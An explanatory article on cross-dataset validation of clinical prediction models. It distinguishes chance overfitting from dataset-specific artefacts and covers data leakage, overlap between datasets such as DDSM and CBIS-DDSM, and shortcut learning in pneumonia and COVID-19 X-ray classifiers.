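# Cross-dataset validation as a test of overfitting in clinical machine-learning models

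## Overfitting, dataset artefacts and testing on a second dataset

In cross-dataset validation, researchers train a prediction model on one dataset and test it on another from a separate source, such as a different hospital. Clinical models usually take a scan, a physiological signal or health-record entries and return a diagnosis, a measurement or a risk. They often score well on their developers' data and worse on patients elsewhere, and a common explanation is overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, define overfitting as fitting "unimportant idiosyncrasies in the development data" to the point where the model performs poorly on new data. A model whose error barely rises on the second dataset therefore seems not to have overfitted much.

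Hassan, Hathah and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques*, used two datasets to test a neural network that detects brain tumours in MRI scans. Dataset A held 253 images from Kaggle, a public site for sharing data. They set 25 of these aside, and the trained network classified all 25 correctly. On dataset B, a different Kaggle collection of 3,000 images, it classified 96% correctly. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the change of data source and write that it "does not indicate overfitting".

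Other papers make the same inference. Sayyari, Magsudy and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of predictive factors for fatty liver in children and adolescents*, saw accuracy fall from 90.5% to 87.5% on an outside dataset and concluded that they had mitigated overfitting. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test*, found that most scores rose at two outside hospitals and concluded that their models had not overfitted. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of predictive models for the hemodialysis adequacy index (Kt/V)*, state as a general rule that a small performance gap indicates no substantial overfitting.

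"Overfitting" can refer to at least three different faults, and a second dataset is the natural check for only one of them.

### Datasets and kinds of validation

An algorithm learns from the patients in the training data, and its developers then measure its error on the patients in the test data. In the brain tumour study, 228 of the original images went into training and 25 into testing.

In internal validation, the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. The developers can split the patients once at random or use k-fold cross-validation. With k = 5, they divide the patients into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. External validation uses new patients, usually from another place or a later period. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, point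 out that the model must be tested as it stands, without refitting. Li and colleagues did both kinds of validation, training on 677 dialysis patients and testing first on 220 they had withheld, then on 120 more from three institutions that had supplied no training patients.

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) distinguish internal validation, which concerns reproducibility and overfitting, from external validation, which concerns transportability, meaning whether performance carries over to a different population or setting. By this distinction, Hassan and colleagues used external validation to answer a question about overfitting that belongs to internal validation.

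Populations differ partly in their case mix, which includes patients' ages, the severity of their disease, their other illnesses and the share who have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The same model can perform differently in two such groups.

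### Measures of performance

For a yes-or-no prediction the simplest measure is the error rate. Four per cent of 3,000 scans is 120 wrong answers.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), often called the c statistic. This is the probability that, in a random pair of one patient with the outcome and one without, the model assigns the higher risk to the patient with the outcome. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients and obtained 0.81, so the model ranked about 81 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

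Good ranking does not guarantee few classification errors. On dataset B, the brain tumour network missed 5% of the tumours even though its AUROC rounded to 1.00. It ranked nearly all the scans with tumours above those without, but its cut-off between "tumour" and "no tumour" was wrong for the new images.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. The heart-attack model was accurate on average, with 1.01 observed deaths for every expected one, but its calibration slope was 0.72. A slope below the ideal value of 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. Where the model predicted risks above 30%, the actual risks were 5 to 30 percentage points lower. The model's AUROC of 0.81 does not show this error.

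For a continuous outcome researchers commonly use the root mean squared error, or RMSE: they square each prediction's error, average the squares and take the square root. Two predictions that miss by 3 and 4 units have an RMSE of √((9 + 16)/2), about 3.5. The related measure R² compares the squared error with the spread of the outcome itself:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the outcome)

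R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect model. Li and colleagues predict Kt/V, a measure of how thoroughly a dialysis session clears urea from the blood. Their best single model had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.2258 in internal validation, where the standard deviation of Kt/V was 0.309. That gives R² = 1 − (0.2258/0.309)², or about 0.47, close to the 0.463 they report.

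The choice between RMSE and R² matters when a model is tested on a second dataset. The same model's RMSE fell to 0.1633 on the external patients, and Li and colleagues suggest that the narrower spread of Kt/V there (a standard deviation of 0.257) may be the reason. The narrower spread can explain only part of the improvement. It would have lowered the RMSE to about 0.188 if R² had stayed at 0.463, but R² also rose, to 0.593.

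### Three faults with one name

Any sample of patients contains chance patterns, and a flexible model can learn them as if they were rules. Collins and colleagues show the size of this effect with data from CRASH-2, a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They built a model of death within 28 days from four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten noise variables, and repeated this 500 times at each of several sample sizes. A model developed on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. In small samples, the AUROC on the patients used for training ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was far too high on average. When they trained on 70% of a small sample and tested on the other 30%, the test AUROCs were much lower and varied widely.

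Held-out patients from the same source are enough to reveal overfitting, because they do not share the coincidences of the training sample. Bootstrapping also reveals it, without holding out any patients. The developers sample the original patients with replacement, rebuild the model on that sample, and measure how much better it performs there than on the original data. The average difference over about 500 repeats is the optimism, which they should subtract from the original model's score.

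Held-out patients stop being a fair test once developers use the results to make decisions about the model. Suppose developers test 20 models on the same 100 patients, and each model has a true accuracy of 80%. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87% by luck. The real inflation is smaller because models tested on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes. Collins and colleagues describe a cruder version, in which researchers who dislike a result split the data again until they get a better one. They liken this to P hacking, which means rerunning an analysis until it reaches statistical significance.

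Milder forms are easy to find. Hassan and colleagues chose their network, optimiser and settings in preliminary experiments on all 253 images of dataset A, including the 25 later held out as the untouched test set. Li and colleagues call their 120 external patients the ultimate independent test set, but they also ranked their eight models on those patients and combined the top three into the final model. The ranking affected the selection, since one of the three, gradient boosting, had come only fifth in internal validation by RMSE. Luck in the selection probably improved the external result only slightly, because all eight external errors lie between 0.163 and 0.179, but the test is no longer fully independent.

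Developers can check for overfitting to a reused test set with a fresh one from the same source, opened only once, after every choice is final. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) applied a similar check to image recognition, where researchers had tuned models against the same public test images for about a decade. Accuracy dropped on newly collected images. If tuning were the cause, the latest models' advantage over older ones should have shrunk, because they had been tuned the most. It grew instead, and the paper attributed the drop mainly to differences between the old and new images. This result is somewhat reassuring about reused test sets, but the public ones contain thousands of images, and chance can affect results far more in a clinical test set of 120 patients.

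A dataset-specific artefact is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset because of how the data were collected, not because of the disease. Van Calster and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures. Its developers split the data at random, trained the network on 17,587 radiographs and tested it on 5,970 from other patients, which gave an AUROC of 0.78. When they compared fracture cases only with non-fracture cases of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and history of falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched cases on the scanner's model and manufacturer and on how urgently a doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance.

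Age and recent falls predict fractures, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 reflects the loss of legitimate information and does not count against the network. The further drop to 0.52 is damaging because it suggests that the rest of the performance came from how the hospital had handled the patient. Testing on held-out patients did not reveal this because they had passed through the same scanners and ordering system as the training patients, so the shortcut worked equally well for them. A larger test set of the same kind would only have made the estimate of 0.78 more precise.

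*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* explains that when training and test patients are drawn at random from one sample, both follow the same distribution. Any peculiarity of the sample is therefore present in both sets. Exposing an artefact requires data in which its link to the label is broken or different. A second dataset may provide this, but separately collected datasets can share the same recruitment biases. The study by Dong and colleagues contains a likely example of a shared shortcut. Their model for heart-valve disease relies most on the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Patients with valve disease often take anticoagulant drugs, which raise the INR, and Dong and colleagues concede that the abnormal values probably reflect the medication and not only the progress of the disease. Doctors at outside hospitals prescribe these drugs too, so the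 model's good external scores are to be expected.

### The gap

Write E(A→A) for the internal error, the error of a model trained on dataset A and tested on held-out patients from A. Write E(A→B) for the external error of the same model, tested on dataset B. The gap is the difference between them:

gap = E(A→B) − E(A→A)

For a score where higher is better, such as AUROC or R², the error is 1 minus the score. A negative gap means that the model did better on the second dataset than on the original one, as the dialysis model did (0.1633 − 0.2258 = −0.0625 in RMSE).

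For the brain tumour network, the gap is four percentage points (4% − 0%). The 0% figure is unreliable because a model with a true error rate of 4% would still classify all 25 images correctly about 36% of the time. Five-fold cross-validation on dataset A gave an accuracy of 98.3%, and using the corresponding 1.7% error rate as the internal figure reduces the gap to 2.3 points.

The gap between a model's error on held-out patients from A and its error on patients from B largely excludes the effect of chance fitting. Chance fitting harms the model on every patient it has not seen, so it raises both errors and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of its training patients, 20% of held-out patients from A and 21% of patients from B. The gap is only one percentage point, although the model does far worse on new patients than on those it was trained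 on. Someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that the model had not overfitted.

Researchers can also run the test in reverse, training a second model on B and testing it on A. This gives a 2×2 table of errors. Besides the two gaps, researchers can use it to calculate the transfer loss, E(A→B) − E(B→B), which compares the model trained on A with one trained on B, and the difficulty difference, E(B→B) − E(A→A).

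The two gaps can differ widely. *Harmonizing Healthy Cohorts to Support Multicenter Studies on Migraine Classification* reports a two-way test of models that use brain MRI to separate people with chronic migraine from healthy people. Averaged over four types of classifier, the AUROC of models trained on the first dataset fell by 0.229, from 0.753 on that dataset to 0.525 on the second, which is close to chance. The AUROC of models trained on the second dataset fell by only 0.024, from 0.647 on that dataset to 0.623 on the first. A team that had run only the second test could have reported that its models transferred with almost no loss. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* also found a difference between directions at two Boston hospitals. A model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and tested at Massachusetts General Hospital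 did significantly better than one trained at Massachusetts General and tested at Beth Israel Deaconess.

Any such result leaves open what a large or small gap shows about the model, and why the gap should depend on which dataset the researchers trained on.

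## How a two-way test between datasets is run

A two-way test needs two datasets that record the same outcome and the same inputs in different patients. Researchers train one model on dataset A and another on dataset B, then test each model on held-out patients from both. Mistakes in preparing the data can distort any of the four results, either creating a gap between a model's results on the two datasets that has nothing to do with the model or hiding a real one.

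### Matching outcomes and inputs

The labels have to mean the same thing in both datasets. HAM10000 and ISIC 2019 are public collections of dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. *FedSwin-LHTP* lists seven diagnoses for HAM10000 and eight for ISIC 2019, which has a separate class for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. A model trained on HAM10000 cannot predict that class, so it will misclassify every image in it, however well it has learned the other diagnoses.

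Researchers can merge classes until the two datasets' lists match, or drop the classes that do not match. Abdelbaki, Alshaya and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning with Attention-Based Fusion for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, merged the diagnoses into malignant and benign. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* excluded the "unknown" category from the official ISIC 2019 test set because the training data lack it. This cut the test set from 8,238 images to 6,191. The exclusion makes the comparison fairer, but a clinic cannot turn away patients whose lesions fit no category, so the result probably overstates how well the model would perform in practice.

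Mismatched labels can also produce results that make no sense. *Explainable Breast Cancer Detection Using Hierarchical Multi-Scale and Edge-Aware Transformer Networks* (Badawi, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) reports training and testing a breast cancer classifier across four mammography datasets. One of them, CBIS-DDSM, has benign and malignant cases but no normal ones. In another, MIAS, 208 of the 322 images are normal. A model trained only on CBIS-DDSM has no "normal" class to choose, so it should misclassify all 208 and score at most 35% on MIAS, but the reported accuracy is 98.6%. That score is possible only if the test left out the normal images, in which case it can't be compared with the 99.1% for a model trained and tested on MIAS with all three classes.

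The problem is harder to see in health records. Death is the same event in every hospital, but researchers have to infer sepsis or kidney injury from records, which hospitals keep differently. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of models that predict deterioration in intensive care, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that models of death transfer better, as one might expect from this difference, and found none.

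The inputs need the same care. A creatinine level of 1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L, and a model trained on the first unit will treat values in the second as a sign of extreme kidney failure. Inputs may also be missing. Abdelbaki and colleagues filled in missing ages with the average age in the training set and gave missing sex or lesion location a new category, "unknown". This works when a few values are missing. But if dataset B has no ages, every patient in it gets the same age, and the model's error may rise a good deal without any overfitting because it has lost one of its inputs. It is cleaner to train both models without that input. Of the 84 externally validated studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues found, 22 did not state how they handled missing data.

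### Splitting by patient

Researchers then divide the patients in each dataset into a training set and a test set. All images of one patient must go in the same set, because two views of the same breast are far more alike than views of two different women.

CBIS-DDSM is easy to split incorrectly by patient. The Cancer Imaging Archive's page for the dataset, *Curated Breast Imaging Subset of Digital Database for Screening Mammography (CBIS-DDSM)*, warns that the files appear to describe 6,671 patients when there are only 1,566. Participant 00038 alone has ten patient IDs, because each ID also encodes the breast and the view. A second official portal, Imaging Data Commons' *Collection CBIS-DDSM*, still lists 6,671 subjects. Splitting on the patient ID can put images of a woman's left breast in the training set and images of her right breast in the test set.

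The ready-made split of CBIS-DDSM, described in *A curated mammography data set for use in computer-aided detection and diagnosis* (Lee, Gimenez and colleagues, 2017), divides mass cases and calcification cases into training and test sets separately. Some patients have both, so a team that pools the two kinds of case may train and test on the same patient.

Some datasets do not identify patients. The record for *Challenge 2018* from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose 10,015 training images are those of HAM10000, lists 7,470 lesions but no patients. Researchers can keep all photographs of one lesion together when splitting the data, but not all lesions of one person. Abdelbaki and colleagues report splitting by patient, which for HAM10000 would have required identifiers from elsewhere. *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets* split an earlier ISIC collection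 by image because it also lacked patient identifiers, and warned that this may inflate the accuracy.

Leakage of this kind makes the internal error too low but doesn't lower the external error, because the patients in B are new to the model. A careless split therefore exaggerates the gap between the two errors, and a model may seem to transfer badly because its internal error was underestimated.

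### Fixing every choice before the test

Many preprocessing steps use something learned from the data, such as the mean and spread used to standardise a variable, the value that replaces a missing entry, or the list of variables to keep. For the model trained on A, researchers should derive all of these from A's training patients and apply them unchanged to B.

Suppose a blood marker averages 100 units in A, with a standard deviation of 20, and 120 units in B. Standardised with A's mean and standard deviation, a patient from B with a value of 120 scores (120 − 100)/20 = +1. If the researchers use B's own mean instead, the same patient scores 0, which removes the difference between the hospitals' averages before the test begins. This can be a sensible way to adapt a model to a new hospital, but it requires a sample of that hospital's patients, and the result no longer shows how the original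 model from A performs.

Badawi and colleagues write that, to avoid leakage, they did all preprocessing before splitting the data. This order is wrong, because preprocessing before the split can cause leakage. It probably did little harm here. They scaled each image by its own darkest and brightest pixels and then applied fixed constants from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so neither step passed information from one patient to another.

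A model that outputs a risk needs a cut-off before it can classify anyone. Researchers should choose the cut-off on A and keep it for B. With a new cut-off chosen on the second dataset, the brain tumour network of Hassan and colleagues would have detected many of the tumours it missed there, but a hospital using the original cut-off would still have missed them.

Every other model setting should also be chosen without using the test dataset. Tang, Huang and Feng (2026), in *A Two-Stage Contrastive Learning Framework*, ran a two-way test of a chest X-ray classifier between two small datasets, REFLACX and EGD. In later experiments, they trained on REFLACX and used EGD for validation while comparing six sizes for the model's store of reference features and several ways of combining its layers. A score on EGD after such a search is partly the result of choosing settings that did well on EGD.

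In a two-way test, researchers might choose the best network design by cross-validation on dataset A, test the model on dataset B, and then use the same design to train on B and test on A. The second test is not fully independent, because the researchers used data from A's patients to choose the design. They can avoid this by fixing the design in advance or by repeating the whole search separately inside each training set.

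Training set size also matters, because models usually improve with more data. If A is ten times as large as B, the model trained on A may transfer better for that reason alone. Tang and colleagues therefore cut REFLACX from 2,616 images to 1,083, the size of EGD, and kept the share of each disease as constant as they could. It is unclear whether they made this cut in every run, because the AUROC they report for the reduced set (0.8296) and the other four measures are identical to those in their main comparison, where they describe no reduction.

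Researchers who equalise the dataset sizes discard patients and may end up with a worse model than the larger dataset could support. It is best to report results for both the full and equalised datasets, and to average the equalised results over several random subsets.

### Filling the four cells

The results go into a table with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. Abdelbaki and colleagues report all four cells for ISIC 2019 and HAM10000. Converted to errors (100 minus the AUROC in per cent), they are:

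| Trained on | Tested on ISIC 2019 | Tested on HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| HAM10000 | 8.3 | 3.7 |

With ISIC 2019 as A and HAM10000 as B, the gap is 9.0 − 4.2 = 4.8 points for the first model and 8.3 − 3.7 = 4.6 for the second. Each gap compares one model's results on two sets of patients (same row), while the transfer loss compares two models on the same patients (same column). The transfer loss is 9.0 − 3.7 = 5.3 points on HAM10000 and 8.3 − 4.2 = 4.1 on ISIC 2019. The difficulty difference is 3.7 − 4.2 = −0.5 points, so the two datasets were about equally hard for the models trained on them.

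Most external validations fill only the first row. That is enough to calculate the gap, but without E(B→B) readers cannot tell whether a model trained on B would have done better there. An error of 9% is disappointing if a local model gets 3.7%, but quite good if the local model gets 10%. If a paper reports only E(A→B), readers have nothing to compare it with.

Tang and colleagues report the external AUROCs, 0.8296 from REFLACX to EGD and 0.8284 in the other direction, but not the internal ones. They take the similarity of the two scores as evidence that the model did not overfit to its source, arguing that overfitting would have severely degraded performance. But performance could have fallen by a similar amount in both directions. In the skin lesion table, the external errors are also close, at 9.0 and 8.3, and both models did more than four points worse than on their internal tests. If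 the chest X-ray models had internal AUROCs of 0.90, each would have lost about 0.07.

The two rows also belong to different models, which share a recipe (the network design, preprocessing and method of choosing settings) but have different fitted weights. A two-way test therefore shows how well the recipe transfers when researchers train on one dataset at a time. It does not test the model a team would most likely release, which is a third one trained on A and B together.

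That third model may well be better, since it has seen more patients and more variety, but no patients outside its training data remain to confirm this. Tang and colleagues both trained and validated a model on the merged data, so its AUROC of 0.8241 is an internal result. An external test of the combined model needs a third dataset. With several sites, researchers can instead leave out each site in turn, though the model they finally release is again trained on all of them.

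### Datasets that share patients

An external test requires patients whose data were not used to develop the model, and datasets with different names can contain the same patients. DDSM, the Digital Database for Screening Mammography, holds 2,620 cases from four American institutions. CBIS-DDSM, the Curated Breast Imaging Subset of DDSM, adds no new patients. To make it, Lee and colleagues converted the DDSM images to a modern file format, removed those in which a mammographer could not clearly see the marked mass, and redrew the outlines of the remaining masses.

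Badawi and colleagues reported an accuracy of 98.8% when training on CBIS-DDSM and testing on DDSM, and 98.7% in the other direction. They acknowledge that CBIS-DDSM derives from DDSM but treat the two as "independent datasets with non-overlapping patient cases". That is almost impossible given their class counts for DDSM, which add up to 2,610 of its 2,620 cases, because all 1,566 patients in CBIS-DDSM come from DDSM. They removed duplicate images during preprocessing but do not describe comparing one dataset with the other.

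It is possible to estimate how much this matters. They put 70% of each dataset into training. If they drew the two splits independently, a model trained on CBIS-DDSM had already seen about 42% of the DDSM test patients (1,566/2,620 × 70%). A model trained on DDSM had seen about 70% of the CBIS-DDSM test patients. Write q for the share of test patients whom the model saw in training. The reported external error is then

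reported error = q × (error on seen patients) + (1 − q) × (error on new patients)

Let q be the share of patients in the external dataset that the model has already seen. A badly overfitted model with an error of 1% on patients it has seen and 20% on new ones would have an external error of about 12% when q is 0.42 and 6.7% when q is 0.70. Overlap therefore shrinks the gap between internal and external error, and it does so most for models that have memorised their training data, the models the test is meant to detect.

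Overlap between datasets cannot explain all the high scores in this study, because a model trained on MIAS, a separate collection, scored 98.7% on DDSM. But DDSM and CBIS-DDSM do overlap, so the two results between them are not evidence of transfer.

The skin lesion results have the same problem. ISIC requires users to credit the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019 to three source datasets, one of which is HAM10000. The documentation for Owkin's *Fed-ISIC 2019*, a version packaged for machine-learning research, also describes ISIC 2019 as an aggregate of the three. If the training set includes all 10,015 HAM10000 images, they make up about 40% of it.

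Abdelbaki and colleagues nevertheless present their cross-dataset evaluation as external validation on "independent cohorts". They describe resizing the images, removing hairs and ruler marks, and merging labels, but not searching for shared images. They also put 70% of each dataset into training. Unless they removed the shared images without saying so, the model trained on ISIC 2019 had probably seen about 70% of the HAM10000 test images, and the model trained on HAM10000 had seen about 28% of the ISIC 2019 test images. Both models still lost more than four points, and they would probably have lost more on lesions from a new clinic.

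The ISIC collections, which were released for a series of competitions, often share images. *Melanoma segmentation using deep learning with test-time augmentations and conditional random fields* merged the 2016 and 2017 training sets, which total 2,900 images, and had 2,150 left after removing duplicates. A single collection can also contain duplicates. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, which describes the 2020 collection, reports that 425 images are pixel-for-pixel identical to others because of a clerical error.

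*Efficient Dermoscopic Lesion Segmentation via Multi-Directional State-Space Modeling and Frequency-Aware Boundary Refinement* describes a more careful procedure. The researchers trained on images from ISIC 2017 and 2018 and tested on 200 images from HAM10000. Before running any experiments, they removed exact duplicates by comparing image identifiers and file hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. They then used perceptual hashing, which gives similar codes to images that look alike, and inspected suspicious pairs by eye. They chose all settings using the ISIC data and did not adjust any thresholds on the HAM10000 images.

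The perceptual step is necessary because a file hash changes whenever someone resizes an image or saves it in another format. DDSM and CBIS-DDSM use different file formats, so comparing file hashes would find no duplicates between them. Original case numbers, where they survive, are safer than either kind of hash because they also reveal different images of the same patient.

Two datasets from the same hospital are likely to share that hospital's artefacts, even if they have no patients in common. REFLACX and EGD both come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Tang and colleagues' two-way test between them therefore cannot support their conclusion that the model had learned "stable pathological semantics rather than source-domain artifacts".

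### Pretrained models that have seen the test data

Even after a team removes the overlap between A and B, the model's earlier training may have included images from B. Developers now often start with a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of data, and adapt it to their own task. Tang and colleagues mention one for chest X-rays that was trained on several public datasets in turn. If B was one of them, a team that adapts this model to A and tests it on B is using test images the model was already trained on, possibly with their labels.

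The effect on the table depends on which datasets the pretraining included. If it included only B, the external error E(A→B) is likely to be too low, and the gap for the model trained on A shrinks. If it included both datasets, all four errors may be too low, and none of them is an estimate of error on new patients. The gaps may then be small simply because neither dataset is new to either model.

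Pretraining does not bias the test if its data come from a different source than the test data. Tang and colleagues pretrained their network on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and then used images from Boston, so this part of their design is sound. CheXpert would not be a fair external test for the same network.

Researchers can check for this kind of contamination when the developers of the pretrained model publish a list of its training data. Without such a list, a public dataset is a poor choice for the external test, because the model may have been trained on it. Data that have never been online are a better choice, as are scans or records made after the pretraining ended.

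### How often researchers test on a second dataset

Rockenschaub and colleagues searched for studies published before mid-December 2023 that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care. They counted a model as externally validated only if its developers, or someone else later, had tested it on data from a hospital that supplied none of the development data. Of 572 studies, 84 (14.7%) met this standard. The share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% by the end of the period.

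MIMIC, which holds intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess, and eICU, which covers many American hospitals, are both open to researchers. One or both appeared in 70 of the 84 studies (83.3%), and 36 used no other data. Only seven studies used eICU for both development and external validation, so at most seven could have run a two-way test between eICU and MIMIC. Relying so heavily on two datasets also weakens the external tests, because researchers who have read dozens of papers on MIMIC know which variables and methods work there and use that knowledge to build a new model before they test it.

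On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower in the external data than in internal validation (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise was 0.140.

Part of the average fall may come from how the review recorded results. Where a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues took the one that did best in internal validation. That choice favours scores that are high partly by chance, so the AUROC would tend to drop a little even at an identical hospital. The review also measures gaps rather than transfer losses, so the average of 0.037 does not show how much better models trained at the new hospitals would have done.

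## How the test exposes dataset-specific artefacts

A second dataset exposes an artefact if the artefact's link to the disease is different there. Suppose radiographers at hospital A leave a small metal marker in view when they X-ray patients on the wards, where most of the sick patients are. The marker appears on 90% of sick patients' images and 10% of healthy patients' images. A rule that labels patients sick only if the marker is present is right for 90% of each group. It is just as accurate on held-out patients from hospital A, because the same radiographers X-rayed them.

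At hospital B the marker is equally common in both groups. For any hospital with as many sick patients as healthy ones,

accuracy of the rule = ½ × (share of sick patients with the marker) + ½ × (share of healthy patients without it)

If half of the images in each group at B have the marker, the rule is 50% accurate. If 80% have it, the rule gets 80% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones right, so its accuracy is again 50%. The error has risen from 10% to 50%, a gap of 40 percentage points.

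The gap depends on how much the link between the marker and the disease changes between the hospitals. If the marker appeared on 70% of B's sick patients and 30% of its healthy ones, the rule would be 70% accurate and the gap would be 20 points. If the shares were 90% and 10% again, there would be no gap, even though the rule uses no information from the lungs.

Even when images also contain real signs of the disease, a model trained as intended can rely on the marker, because the marker can be the best predictor in the training data. Suppose a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals, independently of the marker within each group. At A, seeing the shadow multiplies the odds of disease by 4 (80/20), and seeing the marker multiplies them by 9 (90/10). The marker is the stronger evidence, so the most accurate possible model at A classifies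 every patient by the marker alone, even when the shadow suggests the opposite. That model scores 90% at A and 50% at B, while a model that used only the shadow would score 80% at both.

In this example, the AUROC of the best model at A falls less steeply, from 0.95 at A to 0.65 at B. It stays above 0.5 because the model still ranks patients with the shadow above otherwise similar patients without it.

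### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what they believed was the first study of whether neural networks for radiology generalise to other hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

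They trained the same network design three times, on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both. These are the AUROCs on held-out patients:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH model lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model lost 0.085 at NIH. Both falls were statistically significant. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana, but this is weak evidence that they transferred well. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the NIH model there is wide, from 0.644 to 0.807.

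The model trained on data from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled patients, but only 0.733 on the NIH patients and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. Given the hospitals' pneumonia rates, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH in about 73% of the pooled pairs. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, scores 0.861 on the pooled set.

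The combined model scored 0.815 in Indiana, where knowledge of the other two hospitals does not help. This was 0.116 below its internal score but the highest of the three Indiana scores. The external test therefore showed that the internal score was inflated, but not that pooling the data made the model worse.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

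Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network correctly identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai were taken on the wards or in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could gain accuracy by recognising the scanner.

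Zech and colleagues distinguish this failure from overfitting in the traditional sense. They stopped training when performance stopped improving on a separate group of patients from the same source, and they calculated every score on held-out patients. These steps limited fitting to chance patterns in the training data, but the models still lost accuracy on data from other sources.

### COVID-19 classifiers

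Early in the pandemic, many teams built COVID-19 classifiers by taking all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative X-rays from another. Any visible feature found throughout the first collection but absent from the second, such as a marker, would therefore appear on every positive image and no negative one.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) recreated this design and tested it in both directions. Dataset I had 408 positive images, which other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Dataset II, meant as a fairer case, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from the Valencia region of Spain. The same research team had published both sets of Valencia images, but the positives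 came from several hospitals and the negatives from one.

DeGrave and colleagues found that models trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. The researchers had expected models trained on Dataset II to learn fewer shortcuts, but those models also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and badly on the other. The positive and negative images in Dataset II came from one region, but this was not enough to prevent shortcuts because the two groups still came from different collections and periods.

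DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the performance gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network was not the cause. The gap could also have arisen because the two datasets defined the disease differently. Images in Dataset I often came from scientific papers and probably showed visible lung damage, whereas a positive case in Dataset II needed only a positive laboratory test. However, the gap remained when the researchers relabelled Dataset II so that only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. Ruling out these explanations makes artefacts the most likely cause, but does not show directly that they caused the gap.

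Janizek said in an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that better data had a large effect, while the choice of network had a limited one. Janizek and DeGrave recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases, so that the source of an image doesn't reveal its label, at least if the proportions are similar across institutions.

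*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVID-19 datasets with "shortcut detectives", networks that each check one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative images, a diagnostic model could use the same property. The detectives found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A negative result applies only to the properties the detectives check.

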